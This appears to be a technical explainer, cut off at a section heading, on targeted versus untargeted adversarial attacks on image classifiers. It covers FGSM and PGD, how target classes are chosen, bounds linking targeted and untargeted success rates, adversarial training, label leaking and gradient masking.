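# Do defences against targeted adversarial attacks also stop untargeted ones?

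## Targeted and untargeted attacks on image classifiers

An adversarial attack on an image classifier makes a small, deliberate change to an image, usually too slight for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. For example, if the attacker wants a photograph of a cat to be classified as a truck, the attack fails if the classifier answers "dog". Many defences rely on a target class, whether in the examples they train on, in a test they run on each incoming image or in a decoy they plant. A defence designed against one kind of attack may not stop the other, partly because the two kinds follow different gradients and so search different parts of the space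 around an image.

Most experiments on this question use two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs, and some classes are similar, such as different breeds of sled dog.

### The classifier, the two goals and the attacker's knowledge

A classifier with K classes takes an image x and computes one raw score per class, the logits z_1 to z_K. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

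p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier's answer, C(x), is the class with the largest logit. Let y be the true class and t the target class. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the two goals as conditions on the answer for the altered image x′:

Untargeted: C(x′) ≠ y

Targeted: C(x′) = t, where t ≠ y

In either case, x′ has to stay within the perturbation budget ε. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ distance), so with a budget of 8/255, no colour value may change by more than 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Some papers instead use the Euclidean distance or the number of pixels that differ.

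Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, which is separate from the attacker's goal. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how any defence works. An attack designed around that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. A black-box attacker has less information. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial images against it and tries them on the real one. In a score-based attack, the attacker queries the real model and sees its output probabilities, while in a decision-based attack the attacker sees only the predicted class. Nearly all the attacks that Dong and colleagues implemented, at every level of access, have both an untargeted and a targeted version.

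### One step and many steps

The conditions above are all-or-nothing, which gives an attacker no slope to follow. Attacks therefore work on a smooth substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss that also trains the classifier, L(x, y) = −log p_y. This loss is small when the model is confident of the true class. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which raises the loss in a single step:

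x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The gradient ∇ is with respect to the pixels, and the model's weights stay fixed. Taking the sign moves every pixel up or down by the full budget. The reasoning came from linear classifiers. If an image has n inputs and the weights have average size m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with n, although no input moves by more than ε.

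The targeted version needs two alterations. The target t takes the place of y, and the plus sign becomes a minus, because the attacker now wants the loss on the chosen label to fall. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set the two side by side:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) likens the untargeted step to undoing training and the targeted step to continuing it towards a false label, except that the pixels change instead of the weights.

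Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller step size α and brings the image back inside the budget each time:

Untargeted: x_next = Clip[ x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)) ]

Targeted: x_next = Clip[ x_now − α · sign(∇L(x_now, t)) ]

For the L∞ distance, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. PGD commonly starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it several times from different starts. On an undefended ImageNet model, Kurakin and his co-authors measured error rates of about 63% to 69% under FGSM, which takes a single step, and more than 99% under repeated steps towards the least likely class.

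### What each gradient contains

The two updates look like mirror images, but their gradients behave quite differently on a confident model. Written out in logits, the cross-entropy loss is L(x, y) = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). Differentiating gives

∇L(x, y) = −∇z_y + Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Since the probabilities add up to 1, ∇z_y equals Σ_j p_j ∇z_y, and the terms pair off:

∇L(x, y) = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes j ≠ y

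Each bracket is the direction in which wrong class j gains fastest on the true class. The untargeted gradient is a sum of these directions, each weighted by the current probability of its class. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, conclude from an equivalent formula that an untargeted attack effectively targets the most likely wrong class, since that class usually carries most of the weight. The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the whole gradient shrinks towards zero as p_y approaches 1.

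For the targeted step, put t in place of y and reverse the sign:

−∇L(x, t) = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

When the model is nearly certain of the true class y, the sum is close to ∇z_y, so the step follows ∇z_t − ∇z_y at almost full weight. The gradient fades only as p_t approaches 1, by which point the attack has succeeded.

A toy example with a two-pixel image of a cat shows both effects. The classifier chooses between cat, dog and truck, and its logits are linear in the pixels. For this image, the logits are 6, 3 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.9503, 0.0473 and 0.0024. The gradients of the logits are (0, −2) for cat, (−1, 3) for dog and (2, 1) for truck, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 1 unit.

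| Attack | Direction from the formula | One-step change | New logits (cat, dog, truck) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | (−0.04, 0.24) | (−1, +1) | 4, 7, −1 | dog |
| Targeted at truck | (2.04, 2.76) | (+1, +1) | 4, 5, 3 | dog |

The untargeted direction is almost entirely the dog bracket, (−1, 5), scaled down by dog's probability. The targeted direction is about fourteen times as long and moves the first pixel in the opposite direction. Truck's score starts 6 below cat's and can gain at most 5 on it within this budget, so no permitted change produces "truck". The targeted attack therefore fails, but it still changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

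Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves the classifier's answer to every possible image unchanged, but raises its probability for cat to 0.9999997. The untargeted gradient shrinks to roughly (−0.0000015, 0.0000076), while the targeted direction grows to about (10, 15). FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient doesn't hinder them unless it rounds to exactly zero. If the original logits are multiplied by 50, dog's probability is around 10^−65, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic, and the untargeted attack leaves the image unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated this problem on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD far more effective. This is a simple case of gradient masking,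 in which an attack fails because it has no usable gradient, even though adversarial images exist.

One remedy is to use logits instead of probabilities and maximise the margin, which is the largest wrong logit minus z_y. Its gradient is a single difference, ∇z_j − ∇z_y, where j is the wrong class that currently has the largest logit. Xuan and colleagues do not call such attacks untargeted, because each step moves towards one class that the attack has selected. That describes the loss fairly, but most of the literature names an attack by its success condition. By that usage, an attack that follows a targeted loss is still untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success.

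### Choosing the target class

A targeted attack needs a target class t, and the choice of t can determine how hard the attack is. The most neutral option is to draw t at random from the wrong classes for each image. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) call this the average case. They also report the attacker's best and worst cases, which they find by attacking every wrong class and keeping the easiest or the hardest.

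An attacker can also target the least likely class, the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced this method for ImageNet, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an aeroplane when the image shows a dog.

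The most confusing class is the wrong class with the highest probability. Going by the gradient formula, a step towards this class should work about as well as an untargeted step, and Wang and Zhang (2018) report results consistent with this in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*. They attacked a CIFAR-10 model they had trained on FGSM images with random starts. Its accuracy was 55.8% under FGSM and 55.4% under a one-step attack on the most confusing class, but 75.5% under a one-step attack on the least likely class. Because these attacks take only one step, the results show which direction is most effective at first, not what a longer search could achieve.

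The attacker can also try every wrong class in turn and count a success if any attempt changes the classifier's answer. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, named this procedure MultiTargeted. Each run of PGD maximises one logit difference, z_t − z_y, where t is the target class and y is the true class. In their one-dimensional example, moving the input left raises class 2's logit above the true class's, while moving it right narrows the gap for class 1 but never closes it within the budget. An attack on the margin that starts on the right moves towards class 1 and gets stuck. With two random starts it succeeds 75% of the time, whereas one run for each wrong class always succeeds. This guarantee holds for linear models, given at least one run per wrong class, but not for deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues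 construct cases in which ordinary PGD does better.

Trying every wrong class as a target takes little computation with ten classes but a lot with a thousand. Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 targets per image on ImageNet, and Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard collection of attacks, uses nine targets in each of its two targeted components, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

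### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training uses attacks to build a defence: it trains the model on attacked images labelled with their true class. In the early version of Goodfellow and colleagues, the loss gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM counterparts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its now standard form as two nested problems:

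Find the weights θ that minimise the average, over images x with true class y, of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ within the budget ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, in which PGD holds the weights fixed and searches for the change to the image that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that PGD returns. The attack then restarts against the updated weights. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it, whichever wrong class the attacker wants.

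That promise depends on finding the true maximum, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues offered indirect evidence that PGD comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images and found many separate maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. This makes it less likely that gradient-based attacks are missing maxima with much higher loss, but isolated maxima that such attacks seldom reach may still exist.

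The inner problem contains the true class y and no target, so standard adversarial training trains against untargeted attacks. A designer can replace the inner problem with a targeted step, so that the model learns from images pushed towards chosen classes while the label in the outer problem remains y. Adversarial training is still the dominant defence, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

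### Robust accuracy and target success rate

Researchers usually score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Strictly, an image should count only if no change within the budget can make the model misclassify it. Researchers can't test every such change, so they count the images on which their attacks failed. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, which a stronger attack may lower. Mądry's group reported 46% for its CIFAR-10 model, and the MultiTargeted attack later lowered the figure for the group's public model to 44.03%, at a budget of 8/255. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy under untargeted attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images scores 0% there, and one of the most robust networks in the 2026 study scores 71.07%.

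Targeted attacks are also measured by the target success rate, the share of attacked images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. This rate and accuracy need not add up to 100%, because the model can assign an attacked image to a third class. Suppose a random-target attack on 100 images leaves 60 correctly classified, 25 classified as their targets and 15 classified as something else, such as a cat that was meant to be classified as a truck but was classified as a dog. Accuracy is then 60% and the target success rate is 25%. The 15 images in other classes lower accuracy but don't raise the target success rate.

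Targeted and untargeted success rates can also be computed over different sets of images. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted rate only over images that the classifier classified correctly before the attack, but the targeted rate over all images. A low targeted success rate can coexist with poor robust accuracy, because a defence may only be moving images from the attacker's chosen class to other wrong classes.

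## What resistance to one kind of attack implies about the other

Some relations between the target success rate and robust accuracy hold by logic alone for every classifier, whatever the defence. They partly determine how far the two measures can diverge, and they determine which conclusions an experiment with one kind of attack can support.

### The union of targets and the smallest distance

Take one image with true class y and a fixed budget ε. The classifier gives exactly one answer to each altered image, so any answer other than y is some particular wrong class t. An untargeted attack can therefore succeed if and only if a targeted attack can succeed for at least one of the K − 1 wrong classes. In terms of the altered images within the budget:

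{x′ : C(x′) ≠ y} = the union, over all t ≠ y, of {x′ : C(x′) = t}

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, use sets of these two kinds to define robustness as a distance, namely the smallest change that moves the image into the set. Let d_t be the smallest change that makes the classifier answer t, and let d be the smallest change that produces any wrong answer. The nearest point of a union belongs to whichever set is closest, so

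d = the minimum of d_t over all t ≠ y

In the previous section's two-pixel cat example, the logits were 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, with gradients (0, −2), (−1, 3) and (2, 1). The gradient of dog's logit minus cat's is (−1, 5), so if each pixel can move by up to r, dog can gain at most 6r on cat. Dog starts 3 behind, so it ties with cat at r = 0.5. The gradient of truck's logit minus cat's is (2, 3), so truck can gain at most 5r and closes its gap of 6 at r = 1.2. But that change raises dog's logit to 5.4, while the other two are at 3.6, so the model outputs "dog". To produce "truck", the attacker must also put truck ahead of dog, which requires r to be about 1.62. The targeted distances are therefore 0.5 for dog and 1.62 for truck, and the untargeted distance is the smaller, 0.5.

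| Budget per pixel | Can the attacker get "dog"? | Can the attacker get "truck"? | Can the attacker get any wrong answer? | Success rate with a random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | no | no | no | 0% |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | 50% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 100% |

To find the untargeted distance, it is enough to compare the true class with each wrong class separately, because if a third class overtakes both, the answer is still wrong. *DeepFool* (2015) relies on this for linear classifiers, where the smallest change that fools the classifier is the shortest path to any boundary between the current class and another. CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an image can change before its classification does, also uses this minimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) computes a separate score for each target, and the software library in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox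 v1.0.0* (2018) takes the smallest of them as the untargeted score.

### Which inferences are valid

A defence that stops every possible untargeted attack within a given budget also stops every possible targeted attack within that budget, because a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer to succeed. The reverse holds if the defence blocks targeted attacks towards all K − 1 wrong classes. If it blocks all except one, an untargeted attack may still succeed by producing the remaining class. For example, at a budget of 1, no attack can make the toy classifier answer "truck", but an untargeted attack can always make it misclassify the input.

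Because the relation holds for each image, it also holds for averages over a dataset, provided both rates cover the same images. Images that the model misclassifies before any attack count as untargeted successes without being changed. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier has 80% accuracy, an attacker who may pick the easiest target succeeds on 20% of images without changing them.

Some attackers' goals fall between targeted and untargeted. For example, someone who wants a stop sign to be read as any speed-limit sign would accept several wrong classes, but not every one. This attacker succeeds by reaching any class in the acceptable group, and so succeeds at least as often as an attacker who needs one particular class from that group, and at most as often as an untargeted attacker. Bauer, Reiter and Sharif (2023) found that the usual targeted and untargeted measures don't accurately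 reflect a model's resistance to attacks from one set of classes to another, and defined a separate measure, group-based robustness, for such cases.

### From a random-target rate to an untargeted rate

A random-target test samples one wrong class per image, so it gives only limited information about the union. To see how limited, let m be the number of wrong classes that some change within the budget can produce for a given image. Gowal and colleagues call these the confusing classes. Suppose for now that every attack is ideal, meaning that it succeeds whenever success is possible. A random target is one of the confusing classes with probability m/(K − 1), so the success rate of random-target attacks is

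p = (average of m over all images) / (K − 1)

An untargeted attack succeeds on every image with m ≥ 1. Let u be the share of such images. Each of them counts fully towards u, but contributes only m/(K − 1) to p, which is somewhere between 1/(K − 1) and 1. Images with m = 0 contribute nothing to either. Hence

p ≤ u ≤ min(1, (K − 1)p)

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a random-target success rate of 0.4% is compatible with an untargeted success rate as low as 0.4% or as high as 100%. At that random-target rate, an attack can turn the average image into about four of the 999 wrong classes (999 × 0.004 = 3.996). The untargeted rate is 100% if every image has about four such classes, but only 0.4% if four images in every thousand can turn into any class and the other 996 are immune.

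The gap between the untargeted success rate, u, and the average targeted success rate, p, depends on how often attacks with different targets succeed on the same images. If there are K classes, and an attack can push each vulnerable image into M wrong classes on average, then u = (K − 1)p / M.

| Average number of confusing classes per vulnerable image (M) | Untargeted success rate when p = 0.4% and K = 1,000 |
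|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 50% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 400 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.4% |

If targets succeed independently of one another, a random-target success rate of 0.4% implies an untargeted rate of about 98%, because an image escapes all 999 targets with probability 0.996^999, or 1.8%. That figure is neither a limit nor a best estimate, since independence is a poor assumption for real images. A blurred photograph that the model barely recognises may be open to dozens of targets, while a clear one is open to none. Suppose that half the images are immune, and that each target works independently on the other half with probability 0.8%. The random-target rate is still 0.4%, but the untargeted rate falls to 50%. Dependence can also raise the untargeted rate above 98%. If every image has four close lookalikes, such as other breeds of sled dog, and the attack succeeds for exactly those four targets,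 the untargeted rate is 100%.

A real model matches these numbers. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested an ImageNet model in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* and found that random-target attacks succeeded only 0.40% of the time, while accuracy under untargeted attack was 47.00%. However, the model misclassified 27.3% of the images before any attack.

The upper bound is much more useful when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, a true random-target rate of 0.4% would cap untargeted success at 3.6%. On ImageNet, a cap of 10% would require a true random-target rate of no more than 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts. Qin and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images, so a single success would give a rate of 0.1% and a cap of 99.9%. Even no successes in a test of that size would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which puts the cap at 100%. A random-target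 test on ImageNet therefore can't establish untargeted robustness unless it is far larger than usual or comes with separate evidence about overlap.

### A stronger attack and a weaker defence

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) state in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* that an attack that can produce targeted examples is stronger than one that can produce only untargeted examples. They also state that a defence robust only to targeted examples is weaker than one robust to untargeted examples. These statements seem to conflict, because the defence that stops only the stronger attack is considered the weaker defence.

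Targeted attacks are harder to carry out than untargeted ones, so resistance to them is a weaker guarantee. An attacker who can make a model output any chosen wrong class can also carry out an untargeted attack, which only requires some wrong output. A defence that prevents attackers from causing any error therefore stops targeted attacks too, but a defence that only stops targeted attacks may still let attackers cause other errors.

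Results from targeted attacks can therefore be strong evidence that a defence fails but weak evidence that it works. Engstrom and his co-authors re-tested adversarial logit pairing, an ImageNet defence whose designers had claimed robustness only to targeted attacks. At a budget of 16/255, they made the model predict a randomly chosen target class for 98.6% of images, which was more than they needed to show that it was vulnerable. If the targeted attack had failed, the model might still have been vulnerable to untargeted ones. Earlier researchers had recommended targeted attacks for evaluating attacks on ImageNet, and the designers of logit pairing cited this advice when they chose to train on targeted examples. Engstrom and colleagues object that the advice does not extend to training a defence or showing that one is secure.

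### The dispute over which attack is stronger

Researchers have also disagreed about which kind of attack is stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of their study. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, call targeted attacks "much weaker". Lindqvist (2021), in *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples*, presents these as conflicting views and sides with Kurakin's group based on new experiments. Most of the conflict comes from differences in how each group chose its targets and what it counted as success.

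Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate way of finding the best case, which is the easiest target for each image. Their attacks had no fixed limit on how much they could change an image and reached the target every time, so the best, average and worst cases differ in the size of the change. The table gives the mean size of the change on undefended models, measured as Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

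| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

Reaching a random target took about twice as much change to the image as reaching the easiest one on CIFAR-10, and three times as much on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures probably understate the spread, because the easiest and hardest targets come from a sample of 100. An attacker limited to an amount of change between that needed for the easiest target and that needed for a random one would often cause some error but fail to hit a random target.

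Kurakin and colleagues reported on a 2017 competition whose final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet-style images and set the maximum perturbation, which ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. They also set one target class per image for the targeted attacks, which scored a point only if a defence classified the image as that target. The attackers could neither inspect nor query the defences. The best untargeted attack succeeded in 78% of attempts and the best targeted attack in 40%, although the same team had built both.

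The organisers also mention that the "worst scores" of all the targeted attacks were zero. An attack's worst score is its success rate against the defence that resisted it best, so every targeted attack in the competition met at least one defence that it never beat. Lindqvist misreads the term and concludes that even worst-case targeted attacks are weak, but the organisers did not search for each image's hardest target.

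Lindqvist's own experiments used random targets on a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.3% accuracy on clean images. PGD with a budget of 8/255 reduced accuracy to 10.9% when untargeted and to 44.9% when targeted. This order is expected from the union relation, since a random target is usually not the easiest to reach. The results for Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack are harder to accept. The untargeted version reduced accuracy to 8.5%, but the targeted version left it at 84.0%, almost the same as on clean images. Carlini and Wagner had reached a random target on 100% of their CIFAR-10 images, which would reduce accuracy to about zero because the target is always a wrong class. Their attack has no fixed budget, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an unbounded attack with less than 100% success is being applied incorrectly. Accuracy rose to 85.7% when Lindqvist set the attack to seek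 more confident misclassifications. These results are more likely due to a fault in how the targeted attack was run than to a general weakness of targeted attacks.

The two positions are compatible once the choice of target is specified. The easiest target for an image requires exactly as much change as an untargeted attack does. A random target requires at least as much, and the hardest target requires the most. Targeted attacks therefore succeed less often when the allowed change is fixed, as the competition showed. An attacker who can still hit any target is more capable, as Carlini and Wagner argued. The easiest target matters most for judging a defence, because a defence that fails against it also fails against untargeted attacks.

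### Possible changes and particular algorithms

All the relations above concern the changes that exist within the budget, but experiments measure only those an algorithm finds. The lower bound still holds for measured rates, because every targeted success is also a misclassification. If a random-target attack succeeds on 30% of images, at least 30% are vulnerable to an untargeted attack. The upper bound is no longer guaranteed, because a real attack can miss changes that exist. The measured targeted success rate may then be too low, and the true untargeted rate can exceed K − 1 times that rate.

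A targeted algorithm can find a misclassification that an untargeted one misses. Gowal and colleagues tested this on random linear classifiers with three classes, over a million trials. When a misclassification was possible, untargeted PGD with two random starts found one in 96.16% of cases, while running targeted PGD once for each wrong class always found one. The misses all came from inputs that could be pushed into only one of the two wrong classes, where untargeted PGD succeeded 92.39% of the time. In models with more classes, untargeted PGD also did worse as the number of reachable wrong classes fell. A good defence leaves few such classes, so untargeted PGD becomes less reliable on the models for which researchers most need it.

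Deep networks show the same effect. Qin's group trained two CIFAR-10 models of the same architecture, one by adversarial training and the other with a penalty that keeps the loss close to linear around each image. Under an untargeted attack at 8/255, the adversarially trained model was slightly more accurate, at 55.26% against 54.95%. When the attack targeted every wrong class in turn, the adversarially trained model fell to 49.79% and the other to 52.81%, reversing the ranking. If both attacks had been ideal, each model would have had the same accuracy under either one. The first model's drop of more than five points comes from images whose adversarial examples the untargeted attack failed to find.

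Carlini and colleagues attribute such differences to the targeted and untargeted losses, which are not exact opposites. Numerical error also contributes. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) analyses successful and unsuccessful attacks of each kind separately and identifies rounding and underflow as the main causes of inaccurate gradients. Its proposed loss, which uses a scaling factor to minimise these errors, outperformed the standard attack losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

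An evaluator can reduce the problem by counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. Suppose that, out of 100 images, an untargeted attack breaks numbers 1 to 40 and a set of targeted attacks breaks numbers 11 to 50. Robust accuracy would appear to be 60% if the evaluator used either alone, but together they break 50 images, so it can be no higher than 50%.

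The limit matters just as much for detectors, which try to flag altered images instead of classifying them correctly. A detector that flagged every misclassified image within the budget would stop all untargeted attacks within it, and therefore all targeted ones. Catching the images that one algorithm produces is much weaker evidence, and doesn't prove that the detector would catch another algorithm's images, even if both attacks have the same goal.

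## Adversarial training on targeted examples

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist the altered images that its training attack finds, so changing the attack's goal changes what the model learns. Some designers aimed the attack at a target class to avoid a flaw in one-step training, and others did so to train faster or to keep more accuracy on clean images. In most experiments that compare attack goals, the further the target is from the true class, the less the model resists untargeted attacks.

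### What changes in the inner step

With a target, each round of training has three steps:

1. Pick a target class t other than the true class y.
2. Hold the weights fixed and search within the budget for the change δ that makes L(x + δ, t) smallest.
3. Update the weights to reduce L(x + δ, y), the loss on the true class at the altered image.

Standard adversarial training differs only in step 2, where the attack raises L(x + δ, y), the same loss that the update then lowers. With a target, the update still lowers the loss on the true class, but on an image that the attack chose to make the model predict the target class. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) says that a step towards the least likely class "only indirectly tackles the inner maximization".

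The two-pixel cat from the earlier sections shows the drawback. Suppose each pixel can change by at most 0.6, which is enough to make the classifier label the image "dog" but not "truck".

| Training image | Change | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Answer | Loss on "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0, 0) | 6, 3, 0 | cat | 0.05 |
| Targeted at truck | (+0.6, +0.6) | 4.8, 4.2, 1.8 | cat | 0.47 |
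| Untargeted | (−0.6, +0.6) | 4.8, 5.4, −0.6 | dog | 1.04 |

The attack aimed at "truck" produces an image that the model still classifies correctly, with less than half the maximum loss possible within the budget. Training on that image helps somewhat against "dog", because dog's probability there is 34% and truck's is 3%, so the update mostly lowers dog's score. But training never includes the nearby image that the model gets wrong, so the boundary with "dog" can stay too close to the original image even when the training loss is low.

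How often training targets the nearest wrong class depends on how the target is chosen. A random target is redrawn on every pass through the data, so it can be the nearest wrong class. On CIFAR-10, this would happen about 22 times per image in 200 passes. On ImageNet, the chance of it happening even once in 100 passes is only about 10%. The least likely class is a worse choice than a random one for finding the nearest boundary. The most confusing class is the best of the three, since a step towards it is nearly the same as an untargeted step.

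### Label leaking

Targeted examples became common in adversarial training because of a fault that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016. They trained an ImageNet model on batches in which FGSM images replaced half of the clean ones. The trained model correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 88.7% of FGSM images at 8/255, so the attack had made the images easier to classify.

They named the effect label leaking. FGSM computes its step from the true label and applies a single, simple transformation, so the pattern it adds to the pixels carries information about that label. A model trained on many such patterns can learn to read the label from them. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image built from the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one built without it. An older MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had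 trained on FGSM images also leaked the labels of 79 out of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed, because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

A step towards a target doesn't use the true label. When Kurakin's group trained and tested a model on steps towards the least likely class, its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones at 8/255, so the attack no longer helped the model. The group also compared several one-step methods for training, and tested each resulting model below with FGSM.

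| One-step method used in training | Clean accuracy | FGSM at 2/255 | FGSM at 8/255 | FGSM at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, away from the true class | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Step towards a less certain prediction | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
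| Step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues discounted the high scores in the FGSM row as a product of label leaking. They recommended random or least-likely targets, which scored almost the same as each other. Oddly, training with the predicted class barely improved on no adversarial training, even though the predicted class is the true class for most images.

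Every attack in the table takes a single step. The results therefore show that training on single-step targeted attacks protects a model against a single-step untargeted attack, but not whether the model resists attack or just has a gradient that misleads the attacker.

### Why one-step protection carries over, and why it fails

In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) found the same transfer from targeted to untargeted steps on smaller datasets. They trained on images perturbed towards the least likely class. On MNIST, their model kept 96.7% accuracy under that attack and 94.5% under untargeted FGSM, while an undefended model scored about 10% under either.

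They explained the transfer by comparing gradients. For each image, they computed the gradient at its FGSM version and at its least-likely-class version, and found that the two stayed strongly correlated even for large perturbations. The loss surface looks similar at both points, so a model that learns to handle one kind of image also handles the other. They argue that the transfer works in both directions.

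Na and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results complicate the case for using targets to prevent leaking. A 110-layer network trained only on least-likely-class steps scored 92.3% on clean images but 95.2% on FGSM images at 16/255. Wang and Zhang saw the same pattern in their own CIFAR-10 model, which scored 92.6% on clean images and 97.9% under FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues had reported that leaking vanishes when the attack doesn't use the true label, but their clearest demonstration used the least likely class in both training and testing. Na and colleagues instead tested with FGSM. They found that, at small budgets, the gradient at the FGSM image pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image, so going further in the original direction lowered the loss and raised accuracy.

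Distorted gradients stop an attack that takes a single step, but not one that recomputes the direction after each step. Kurakin's group found this when it trained an ImageNet model on examples made with a single step toward the class the model rated least likely, then tested it against attacks that took repeated steps.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy without adversarial training | Accuracy after training on least-likely-class steps |
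|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Repeated untargeted steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The model failed even when the attack targeted the same class as the adversarial examples it was trained on, so a mismatch between targeted and untargeted goals can't explain the failure. The errors that the targeted attack caused also count as untargeted successes, so the much higher accuracy under the repeated untargeted attack isn't evidence that the model resists untargeted attacks.

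Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the training objective. One-step training can reach a low loss in two ways. The model can become robust, so that no image within the budget has a high loss, or its loss surface can become sharply curved near each training image, so that a single step lands on an image with low loss. The objective doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. They found clear signs of the curved surface in Kurakin's model. The loss after one least-likely-class step was 19% of the highest loss that an iterative attack could find on an ordinary model, but 7% on the adversarially trained one.

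Attacks built on other models confirmed that the trained model was masking its gradient. It misclassified 36.3% of one-step adversarial images made with an undefended network, but only 26.6% of those made with its own gradient. An attacker with full access therefore did worse than one who had never seen the model, which is typical of gradient masking. Using a target class can keep the true label out of the attack, but the model can still distort the gradient that the attack relies on.

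Later methods can still have this problem. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that FGSM training can work, but that starting from the unaltered image or taking too large a step can make accuracy under PGD drop suddenly to 0%, which it called catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model at 16/255 on FGSM images with random starts. It ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD.

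Zhao and colleagues' explanation resembles label leaking. After the collapse, the perturbations contain a pattern common to all images of a class, and the model relies on this pattern like a planted trigger. When they added a training term that rewards perturbations for differing from their class average, the collapse didn't occur, and the model kept 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This remedy acts directly on the label information and needs no target class.

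### Training on the most confusing class

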